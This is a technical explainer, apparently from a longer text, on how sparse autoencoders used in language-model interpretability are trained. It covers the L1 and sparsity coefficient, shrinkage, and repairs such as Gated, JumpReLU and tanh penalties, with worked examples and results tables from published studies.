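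TopK followed by a ReLU solves the same problem when the penalty is replaced with a hard constraint that at most k activations may be nonzero and none may be negative. If no more than k scores are positive, we can keep all the positive ones. Otherwise we have to set some of them to zero. Removing a score u_i adds ½u_i² to half the squared distance from u, so we keep the k largest. If fewer than k scores are positive, the ReLU sets any negative scores that TopK kept to zero. With k = 1 and the tied encoder of the worked example, the scores 3, 4 and 5 become 0, 0 and 5, and the reconstruction is exact.

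Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the derivation explains why TopK SAEs outperform ReLU ones. Because a plain ReLU has no shift, they treat it as the case where λ is close to zero, with hardly any pressure towards sparsity. This explanation is less convincing than the derivation, because a learned encoder bias can supply any shift and the training loss has its own L1 term.

### What later steps would add

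The update subtracts W_dec^⊤ W_dec z, which accounts for what the active latents already reconstruct. This term is zero at z = 0, so the first step can increase several latents in response to the same part of the input. From the second step on, the term reduces the update to a latent whose decoder direction overlaps with those of active latents.

The worked example uses an L1 penalty with λ = 1 and a step size of ½. The first step gives latents a, b and c activations of 1, 1.5 and 2. The second gives 0.9, 1.45 and 2.1. Further steps keep lowering a and b and raising c, and the method converges to 0, 0 and 4. Only c, the correct latent, is then active, and its value is 4 rather than 5 because the L1 penalty lowers it.

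Statisticians call this competition explaining away. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* illustrates it with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof gives no direct evidence about the sprinkler. An encoder that computes each latent from one fixed inner product gives the wet lawn the same weight whether or not the roof is wet.

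### The amortisation gap

An SAE does most of the computation for inference during training, when it learns one encoder to use on every input. This is called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's sparse code and the best code that a separate search for each input could find.

The worked example shows why the gap can be impossible to close. Rows (1, −0.75) and (−4/3, 1) made latents a and b exact at every strength, but no row can do the same for c. Without a bias, a row that ignores a and b must have a zero or negative inner product with each. Since c = 0.6a + 0.8b, the row's inner product with c must then be zero or negative too. A negative bias avoids this problem but makes the latent wrong at nearly every strength.

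O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version for data with n features in d dimensions, where n is larger than d and two or more features can be active at once. They show that an encoder without biases cannot recover every sparse combination exactly. Suppose it could. When feature 1 is active alone, latent 1's score equals the feature's strength, s. When feature 2 is active alone, latent 1's score is zero or negative. When both are active, the scores add, and latent 1's score must still be s, so feature 2 must contribute zero. The same holds for every pair, so each feature affects only its own latent, and the n features produce n linearly independent vectors of scores. But the encoder computes the scores by a linear map from a d-dimensional space, so at most d of these vectors can be independent, which contradicts the assumption.

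The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse combination, so it does not give the size of the error on typical inputs. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had shown one-layer encoders can recover most codes drawn from suitable random distributions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* gives another limitation, assuming that features switch on and off independently and that the activations contain random noise. Under these assumptions, if a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single inner product gives the exact probability that the feature is present. This rules out ReLU but not TopK, where a latent's activation also depends on the other scores.

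O'Neill and colleagues compared the SAE's encoder with an MLP and with iterative sparse coding on synthetic data generated from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered feature strengths. When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, an MLP with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. In the realistic case, where each method also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE, and its dictionary was about 10% closer to the true one. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the MLP's advantage over the SAE's encoder was slightly larger.

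They then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o described 500 latents from each dictionary, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which examples would activate that latent. The last column gives the median F1 score of those predictions, where 1 is perfect.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
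|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer and ReLU (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The iterative method's L0 counts only activations above 0.00001, since none was exactly zero. The method used about half as many latents as the SAE but had a higher error, so the comparison does not show which is better. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised the method for this scale. The MLP encoder did better than the SAE on error, sparsity and F1, and they conclude that interpretable latents do not require a simple encoder. However, the F1 score measures only how well a description predicts when a latent is active, so it does not address Bricken and colleagues' worry about features that the subject model cannot access.

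One can isolate the encoder's part of the problem by freezing a trained dictionary and replacing only the encoder. Mendoza-Smith did this with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the decoder direction that best matches the remaining error, refits the weights of all the directions picked so far, and repeats this k times. On layer 12 of two models, with k = 64, loss recovered changed as follows:

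| Dictionary | Model | Trained encoder | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents, each direction with 7 nonzero coordinates | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.828 | 0.901 |
| 16,384 latents, each direction with 7 nonzero coordinates | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 816 latents, ordinary directions | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.945 | 0.952 |
| 816 latents, ordinary directions | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.873 | 0.880 |

Matching pursuit gained a lot over the encoder only on unusual dictionaries with tied weights, where the encoder rows could not point away from the decoder directions to avoid interference. It gained little on the ordinary dictionaries, but these had fewer latents than the stream's 2,048 dimensions, so they were not overcomplete. The comparison did not include a standard SAE, which has untied weights and an overcomplete dictionary. Matching pursuit was also about 140 times slower, processing 13,000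 tokens per second on one GPU, while the encoder processed 1.8 million.

Better inference cannot make up for a poor dictionary. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the amortisation gap is largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy, as features in language models probably do. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that, in the 2026 paper's controlled experiments, iterative inference on an SAE's learned dictionary failed to close the gap in feature recovery because dictionary learning was the bottleneck. The encoder is partly responsible for the poor dictionary, because its errors during training also affect the updates to the decoder directions.

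*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* therefore removes the encoder from training too. Its method, BeFOND, finds each input's latents by repeated updates and adjusts the dictionary with a rule that compensates for rare features. The researchers compared it with other methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens and 524,288 latents. BeFOND averaged 78.9% accuracy on 113 tasks that classify text using a single latent, against 77.4% for the best SAE trained on the same data. On a test of changing one attribute of an entity without changing its other attributes, it scored 0.827, against 0.748 for the best SAE. A second iterative method, with a more conventional rule for learning the dictionary, did worse than the SAEs on both tests, at 75.1% and 0.685, so iterative inference alone does not explain BeFOND's advantage.

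## The reconstruction and L1 objective, and what the sparsity coefficient does

Training a ReLU SAE means adjusting the encoder and the decoder together to minimise one number, the average over tokens of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty omits absolute values because ReLU activations are never negative. The experimenter chooses the sparsity coefficient λ before training.

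We would learn nothing about the subject model from the error term alone. If an autoencoder has 2d latents whose decoder directions are the d coordinate axes and their opposites, each coordinate of x can pass through one latent when it is positive and another when it is negative, so the reconstruction is perfect for every input. Rotating the axes gives infinitely many other perfect dictionaries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that sparsity distinguishes between them because, if the data tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations would need several active latents where one was enough.

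### Why the penalty is a sum and not a count

The most direct way to keep few latents active is to penalise L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes only in jumps. Lowering an activation from 2 to 1.9 leaves L0 unchanged, while lowering another from 0.001 to 0 reduces it by one. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so it gives gradient descent no information about which activations to lower. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) calls L0 poorly suited to gradient-based methods for this reason. In their Qwen3 SAEs, He and colleagues did penalise L0, but they needed an approximate gradient and a different activation function, JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold.

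Trying every combination of active latents is also infeasible, because there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 latents out of 16,384, and the best choice differs from token to token. The L1 penalty avoids both problems. Its slope is the same for every positive activation, so it keeps pushing a weak activation down until it reaches exactly zero.

*Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024) lists the L2 norm beside L1 as a common substitute for L0. In an SAE, a penalty on the sum of squares would not produce sparsity, because its slope fades as an activation approaches zero. The worked example makes the difference plain. Here are three exact ways to write (3, 4) with the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8):

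| Combination | L0 | L1 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 4b | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| 5c | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 1.5a + 2b + 2.5c | 3 | 6 | 12.5 |

L1 is lowest for the single direction c. The sum of squares is the same for the first two combinations and lowest for the one that uses all three directions.

No dictionary of unit-length directions could reconstruct this x exactly with an L1 norm below 5. Delisle and Tan prove that the activations in an exact reconstruction sum to at least the length of x, and that the sum equals that length only if every active direction points along x. The reconstruction is like a walk from the origin to x in which each active latent adds one straight segment. The L1 norm is the total distance walked, which is shortest when the walk follows a straight line to x.

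Minimising L1 therefore favours a small total activation, which does not always mean fewer latents. Two latents that both point along c, each with activation 2.5, also give an L1 norm of 5. The norm can even be lower with more latents. Writing (1, 1, 1) with the three coordinate axes gives an L1 norm of 3. Two directions on opposite sides of the vector, each at an angle of 60° to it, would also reconstruct it, but they would need activations of √3 each, for a total of about 3.46. Gao and colleagues give this imperfect match between L1 and L0 as one reason to drop the penalty.

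### What the gradient does to a latent

Write d_i for the decoder direction of latent i, and suppose it has length 1. Raising z_i slightly moves the reconstruction by the same amount along d_i. For an active latent, the derivative of the loss on one token is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + \lambda.$$

The inner product measures how much of the remaining error lies along d_i. Gradient descent raises the activation when the inner product is more than λ/2 and lowers it when the inner product is less.

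The L1 penalty sets a threshold for turning a latent on. Let s be the reconstruction error along d_i when latent i is off and the other activations stay fixed. If s is greater than λ/2, the best activation is s − λ/2, which reduces the loss by (s − λ/2)². If s is smaller than λ/2, any positive activation would add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so the best activation is zero.

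For (3, 4) again, now with λ = 2, latent c has s = 5, so its best activation is 4 and the remaining error is (0.6, 0.8). The error is 0.6 along a and 0.8 along b, both below λ/2 = 1, so a and b stay at zero. Iterative sparse coding reached the same solution in the earlier example, where λ was 1 because the squared error carried a factor of ½. The activation of c is again below 5, an effect known as shrinkage.

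In a real SAE, the activations cannot vary independently, because the encoder computes all of them. The derivative above passes through the ReLU to latent i's encoder row and bias, which are shared by all tokens. Once training has converged, the contributions to the bias's gradient average to zero. The error left along d_i then averages λ/2 over the tokens that activate latent i, but it can be well above or below that on any one of them.

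A latent gets no gradient from a token on which it is silent, so a latent that is silent on every token stops learning. ReLU is flat for negative pre-activations, so a small change to the encoder row or bias doesn't change the output. The decoder direction's gradient from the error term is −2z_i(x − x̂), which is also zero when z_i is zero. In the earlier example, the encoder with biases of −20 left all three latents silent on the input 2c. The reconstruction missed the entire vector, yet a training step on that input would change only the decoder bias. Training can switch off a latent that reduces the error too little, but it can't directly switch on a silent one that would reduce the error.

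### The scale loophole

The loss so far doesn't constrain the length of the decoder directions. If we make d_i ten times longer and divide latent i's encoder row and bias by ten, the reconstruction and the set of active latents stay the same, but the latent's activation and its contribution to the penalty fall to a tenth. In the worked example, the direction (6, 8) with an activation of 0.5 adds the same vector to the reconstruction as c with an activation of 5. Rescaling every latent this way, by a large enough factor, brings the penalty as close to zero as we like for any value of λ. Templeton and colleagues call this "cheating" the L1 penalty.

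Gradient descent moves towards the loophole. When z_i is at its balance point, the error along d_i is λ/2, so the gradient of the error term along d_i has magnitude λz_i, and gradient descent lengthens d_i. A larger λ strengthens this effect.

One repair is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. Bricken and colleagues first did this by resetting the lengths after each training step, and Delisle and Tan do the same. The drawback is that Adam, the usual optimiser, bases its steps on running averages of past gradients, and these averages include the lengthening that each reset undoes. Bricken and colleagues got a slightly lower loss by removing the part of the gradient g that is parallel to the direction before Adam used it:

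$$g' = g - (g \cdot d_i)\, d_i.$$

A small step at right angles to a unit vector barely changes its length, so rescaling the vector to unit length afterwards changes little. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, build the constraint into the decoder, which divides each column by its length before using it. Their SAEs read attention queries rather than the residual stream, but without the constraint they could lower the L1 penalty in the same way, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns.

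The other repair lets the lengths vary and charges for them. Anthropic adopted this loss in April 2024:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2.$$

Making d_i ten times longer and z_i ten times smaller now leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty also favours shorter directions, and at the balance point this exactly cancels the lengthening. After training, multiplying each encoder row and bias by the length of the matching decoder direction, then dividing the direction by its length, gives an SAE with unit directions and the same reconstructions.

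Because of this conversion, the two repairs have the same best solutions, so any difference between them must come from how training proceeds. Anthropic believed that weighting by length was the most important improvement over its 2023 recipe, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic changed several other things at the same time and did not test every change separately.

### What λ trades

With the loophole closed, λ sets the trade-off between L1 and squared error. At the optimum, reducing L1 by one more unit would add λ units of squared error. Anthropic trained three SAEs, differing only in λ, on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. Each had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors. The fourth column is L1 divided by L0, which is the average activation of an active latent.

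| λ | L0 | L1 | L1 ÷ L0 | Normalised error (FVU) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.37 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.58 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 1.44 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

Raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the number of active latents by a factor of nine, but L1 by a factor of only 2.4. The remaining activations were therefore larger on average, as one would expect if the penalty removes weak ones first. The reconstruction error rose by a factor of 2.7, while the share of the loss that the SAE failed to recover rose fourfold, from 4% to 16%. The subject model's predictions thus worsened somewhat more than one would expect from the reconstruction error alone.

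L0 responds unevenly to λ. Between the first two rows, L0 falls roughly in inverse proportion to λ. If that trend continued, about 17 latents would be active at λ = 10, twice the actual number. Delisle and Tan found a more uneven response when they added an L1 penalty to a Pythia-1.4B TopK SAE with at most 64 active latents. With a coefficient of 1, L0 was still about 62. It fell to about 50 at a coefficient of 3 and to 8 at a coefficient of 10.

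L0 can also change substantially while the loss barely changes. Anthropic mentions cases where halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the squared error and L1 by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%. This can happen because the objective does not include L0. Comparing two training methods at a single λ can therefore be misleading, even when their losses are nearly equal.

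One also cannot choose λ by looking for the lowest loss, because changing λ changes what the loss measures, and λ = 0 would always give the lowest value. Anthropic says it ultimately picks the coefficients that give the most useful features for later analysis, which requires judging the latents separately from the objective.

### Why λ does not carry over between papers

The appropriate λ depends on the scale of the inputs. If the activations are multiplied by c, λ must also be multiplied by c to keep the same trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual streams of six models without a common scale. They used λ = 0.01 for four of the models, 3 for Gemma 4 26B, and both 300 and 700 for GPT-oss 20B.

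Chen and colleagues attribute the spread in λ to the size of the activations, which differed between models by a factor of up to about 34. By the scaling rule, that explains only a 34-fold difference in λ, but the values ranged from 0.01 to 300, a factor of 30,000. The SAEs may also have differed in how sparse they were. The loss is stated without either fix for the scale loophole, so the decoder directions may have grown by different amounts during training.

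Another obstacle, easy to overlook because it sits in the code, is that some implementations divide the squared error by d. Bricken and colleagues did so without dividing the L1 penalty, although their formula shows an ordinary squared norm. Dividing only the error by d makes the penalty d times as strong in comparison, so

$$\lambda_{\text{sum}} = d\,\lambda_{\text{mean}}.$$

For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, λ = 5 with a summed squared error is equivalent to λ of about 0.0012 with a mean squared error. The sparse coding literature commonly puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which changes the equivalent λ by another factor of two.

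Even within one codebase, each subject model needs its own λ. Delisle and Tan tuned λ towards an L0 of 64 on eight models, using activations that they centred but did not rescale. The coefficients ranged from 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B to 11.93 for Gemma 2 9B. Readers comparing two papers will learn far more from L0 and reconstruction error together than from λ.

### Raising λ gradually

Most recipes phase in the penalty at the start of training. Anthropic starts at λ = 0 and raises it linearly to its final value over the first 5% of training. He and colleagues phase in their penalty on the count over the first 2,000 steps. Because their batches are larger, both schedules cover about 41 million vectors. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of SAEs on a transformer that models disease histories, explains that a gradual increase lets the SAE learn a useful reconstruction before the full penalty applies.

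Starting λ at zero gives the decoder directions time to line up with the data before the full penalty applies. Suppose the inputs have length √d, as in Anthropic's scaling, and the decoder directions are still random. The inner product of x with a random unit direction is then typically about 1 in size. With λ = 5, activating a latent lowers the loss only if it accounts for more than 2.5 units of error along its direction, and fewer than one random direction in a hundred does so on a given token. The full penalty would therefore push nearly all the activations down before the decoder had learned anything, and any latent that went silent on every token would get no gradient to reactivate it.

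### Sweeping λ

No formula gives the λ that produces a desired L0, so researchers train several SAEs with different values of λ and compare them. To compare methods, they often plot reconstruction error or loss recovered against L0, with one point per run. A method is better if it has less error at the same L0. Bricken and colleagues plotted one line per λ, with dictionary size varying along each line, which separates the effects of the penalty and of adding latents. Anthropic tests a change to its training recipe across several values of λ, dictionary sizes and subject models, and generally wants the loss to fall consistently by at least 1%.

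Hitting a particular L0 takes trial and error. Someone who wanted 64 active latents might interpolate from the table above and try λ = 2.6 next. Each attempt requires a new training run, and the λ needed changes with the layer and the number of latents. Delisle and Tan aimed for 64, but their first set of ReLU SAEs had between 49 and 74 active latents, depending on the model. When they repeated the comparison, the range was 58 to 63. Gao and colleagues list this tuning as a drawback of the L1 penalty because it slows down experiments and complicates comparisons between models.

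A sweep also doesn't show which point on the curve is best. Having too few or too many active latents can distort what the latents represent, and the loss doesn't show this distortion.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and later uses

The best-known dictionaries trained with this objective are the three that Templeton and colleagues published for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. They had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three were trained with λ = 5 and with each latent's penalty weighted by the length of its decoder vector.

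Because the researchers held λ fixed, they could compare runs by loss alone and study how best to divide compute between latents and training steps. They varied both in smaller runs. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps as compute increased. They used these trends to decide how long to train the largest SAE.

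In the largest dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, or less than one in 100,000. But about 65% of its latents were dead, compared with 2% in the smallest, so it used fewer directions than its size suggests. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss at λ = 5 tended to go with interpretable latents, but they regarded the loss only as a proxy and wrote that "we have little confidence that it is optimal".

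Later public releases such as Gemma Scope use other objectives, but the ReLU and L1 recipe is still used when the number of active latents must be free to vary. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, chose it over TopK because they wanted to use the number of active latents as a sign that a text was unlike the subject model's training data, and TopK fixes that number in advance. They used unit-length decoder directions and, for the one SAE whose settings they list in full, λ = 2.5.

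They mainly tested a small GPT-2-style model that they had trained only on children's stories without typos. They added typos to new stories and counted the distinct latents active in each one. The count in layer 6 rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word contained a typo. Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the language model infers from the damaged text. But the SAE was trained on the same clean stories, so part of the increase may come from the SAE handling activations unlike its training data poorly.

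## How the L1 penalty shrinks activations, and the repairs

The L1 penalty is there to switch latents off, but it also lowers the activations of the latents that stay on. Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and suppose x is exactly a times that direction. At activation f the loss is (a − f)² + λf, and by the threshold rule derived earlier the best activation is

$$f = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0).$$

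With a = 5 and λ = 1, the loss is lowest at an activation of 4.5, where it is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. The correct activation of 5 gives a loss of 5.00. Training therefore pushes the activation towards the wrong value without increasing sparsity, because the latent adds one to L0 at either value. The penalty is needed only to control whether the latent is on or off, but it keeps growing with the activation once the latent is on.

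Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this result for SAEs in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. Statisticians already knew the effect from the Lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. Every activation loses the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 loses a tenth of its value, one of strength 1 loses half, and one below 0.5 drops to zero.

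### How much real SAEs shrink

Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M and compared the length of each reconstruction with the length of its input. In all layers but the last, the average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89. These ratios overstate the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input even when the SAE is unbiased. For example, if an unbiased SAE misses 19% of the squared length of its inputs, its reconstructions are about 0.9 times as long as the inputs.

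A cleaner measure comes from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They ask what single factor, applied to all the reconstructions, would minimise the squared error. The inverse of that factor is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]},$$

which is 1 for an unbiased SAE and 0.9 in the example above, where 4.5 stands in for 5. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 7B, γ was 0.77 for an SAE with about 10 active latents per token and 0.87 for one with about 46. A larger λ gives both fewer active latents and more shrinkage, as the formula predicts. Those two SAEs had few dead latents. In runs where most latents had died, γ was erratic and sometimes well above 1.

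### The refinement test

To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues ran the encoder on a token, recorded which latents were active, and then re-optimised only those latents' values to minimise the squared error. They kept the decoder fixed and did not let inactive latents switch on or values become negative. If the encoder's values were too low, re-optimising would tend to raise them.

In ReLU SAEs they did rise on average. In TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small synthetic model and found an average change of +22.5% with an L1 penalty and −0.05% with TopK.

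The evidence for shrinkage is the direction in which refinement changes the activations, not the drop in error. Refinement lowered the error for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, because a one-step encoder rarely finds the best activation values even when nothing biases it. It also closed only part of the gap in error between the two. The rest of the gap must come from which latents the SAE activates or from its learned decoder directions, and better values for the same latents can't fix either.

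### One threshold for two decisions

A ReLU latent uses a single bias both to detect whether its feature is present and to estimate how strong it is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues illustrate the conflict between these two tasks with a feature that is present half the time. Interference from other features gives the latent a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and the score has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present.

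Without a bias, the latent is active half the time when the feature is absent. A bias of −1 reduces this to 16%, but it also subtracts 1 from every score, so the average activation when the feature is present falls from 2 to about 1. Doubling the length of the encoder row and the bias brings the average back to about 2 but distorts individual scores, turning 1.5 into 1 and 3 into 4. A cutoff at 1 that leaves higher scores unchanged would avoid both the shrinkage and the distortion.

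This problem would exist without an L1 penalty, but the penalty makes it worse because lowering the bias is one way training can reduce the activations.

### Rescaling after training

The simplest repair leaves training as it is and corrects the activations afterwards. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent a multiplier, applied between the encoder and the decoder, and trained the multipliers without a sparsity penalty. They froze the encoder, so the same latents stayed active.

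Averaged over the layers of Pythia-70M, this removed 6% of the squared error and 16% of the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss) from replacing x with its reconstruction. Training the decoder as well raised the figures to 9% and 24%. When Wright and Sharkey let any part of the encoder train, even just its biases, sparsity collapsed because nothing kept L0 low any more.

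A single multiplier also can't correct all of a latent's activations, because the penalty subtracts a constant from them. With λ = 1, an activation of 4.5 needs a multiplier of 1.11 and an activation of 0.5 needs a multiplier of 2. No multiplier can restore an activation that the penalty has reduced to zero.

The simple formula does not fully explain the corrections either. It predicts that the amount lost does not depend on how often a feature occurs, but latents that were active more often received larger multipliers. Interference between features in a real SAE may partly explain this, though Wright and Sharkey had expected it to affect rare features most.

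### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder into two paths. One path, the gate, decides which latents are active, and the other estimates their values:

$$g = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad z = \mathbb{1}[g > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

The symbol 𝟙[g > 0] is a list of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the gate's score is positive, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, which avoids doubling the size of the encoder. The two paths therefore use the same directions but can have different scales and biases.

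Penalising only the gate's output would be the obvious way to train this, but that output is a step, so no gradient would reach the gate's weights. The loss uses the gate's scores instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(g_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(g)) \rVert_2^2.$$

The third term trains the gate's scores to reconstruct x through a frozen copy of the decoder. Without it, only the L1 penalty would train the gate, which would end up switching every feature off. The gate's scores still shrink, but the SAE uses them only to decide which features are on. The features' values come from a path that the penalty doesn't apply to. When the researchers let the third term train the decoder too, performance got worse, which suggests that it is better if the L1 penalty doesn't affect the dictionary.

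Gated SAEs had a γ of about 1 in the models tested. At many sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 7B, they needed half as many active latents as ordinary ReLU SAEs to recover the same share of the loss. A training step takes up to 50% more compute for a Gated SAE, so the ReLU SAEs had 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from scored Gated latents slightly higher for interpretability, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference could be due to chance.

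Undoing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of this gain. In a one-layer model, the researchers froze an ordinary SAE and learned a scale and shift for each latent's activation, a more flexible correction than Wright and Sharkey's multiplier. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the Gated SAE, which must therefore have learned better encoder or decoder directions.

Another experiment suggests that a strong penalty can make a dictionary worse. The researchers discarded the encoders and used a search procedure to choose the latents for each input. When the search could use only 10 latents, dictionaries trained with about 100 active latents did better than dictionaries trained with about 10. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that, with the encoder left in place, it is sometimes better to train a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and discard its small activations afterwards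 than to train with a strong penalty.

### JumpReLU

Because the two paths of a Gated SAE share their directions, one encoder with a different activation function can do the same job. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ_i and leaves every score above it unchanged:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where u_i is the pre-activation. In the two-dimensional example, the ReLU encoder with biases of −20 reconstructed feature c correctly only at strength 5. With encoder rows equal to the decoder directions, no biases and thresholds of 4.5, a JumpReLU encoder is exact for every strength of c between 4.5 and about 5.6. Above that, interference pushes latent b over its threshold too.

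Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0.$$

Keeping an isolated latent on adds λ to the loss, and switching it off adds a², so the best threshold is √λ. Above this threshold, the best activation is exactly a. Zhu and colleagues derive JumpReLU from a penalty of this kind in the same way that they derive the ReLU encoder from the L1 penalty.

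The difficulty is training the thresholds, because on any one token the loss, like L0 itself, changes only in jumps. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on the few tokens where its score was just above the old one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid u_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

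Here p_i(θ_i) is the density of scores at the threshold, which determines how many tokens a small change in the threshold affects. On each of those tokens, switching the latent off lowers the penalty by λ and adds I_i to the squared error. Gradient descent lowers the threshold if the average added error is larger than λ and raises it if the average is smaller.

A batch contains hardly any scores exactly at the threshold, so the method uses all those within a narrow window of width ε around it. It computes the output with the real step but gives the step an artificial slope inside the window when computing gradients, which is called a straight-through estimator. Widening the window includes more tokens and makes the gradient less noisy, but also less accurate. Only the thresholds receive a gradient from the penalty. The encoder and decoder weights are trained on the reconstruction error alone,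 so the penalty does not shrink the activations.

On three layers of Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents, JumpReLU SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs with the same L0. JumpReLU SAEs also need no third loss term and take less compute to train. Five raters judged 405 latents from JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs and found the three types about equally interpretable. He et al. cite these results as their reason for using JumpReLU on Qwen3 in 2026.

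### The tanh penalty

Another way to stop charging for strength is to keep the ReLU and change the penalty. In February 2024, Anthropic reported on SAEs trained with

$$\frac{A}{B}\sum_i \tanh(B z_i)$$

in place of the L1 term. Near zero this has slope A, so it pushes weak activations down just as an L1 penalty would. For large activations tanh levels off at 1 and the push disappears. With A = B = 1, the slope at an activation of 5 is below 0.0002.

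The next table shows the best activations for an isolated latent at three true strengths under the main repairs. The first four rows use λ = 1, and the last uses A = B = 1.

| Method | Strength 0.4 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, rescaled to be right at 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Gated | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| JumpReLU with L0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| ReLU with tanh | 0 | 1.96 | 5.00 |

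Anthropic's tanh SAEs recovered more of the loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The cause seemed to be latents that were active very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A and B did not eliminate these latents, and Anthropic set the method aside.

One explanation it considered was that an L1 penalty works partly because it keeps pushing down strong activations. The simplest version of this explanation does not fit, because it implies that a large enough tanh penalty would also have removed the frequent latents. Delisle and Tan have since found that the same pressure can help choose between equally accurate reconstructions. When they added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run rose from 6% to 95%.

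### Very frequent latents

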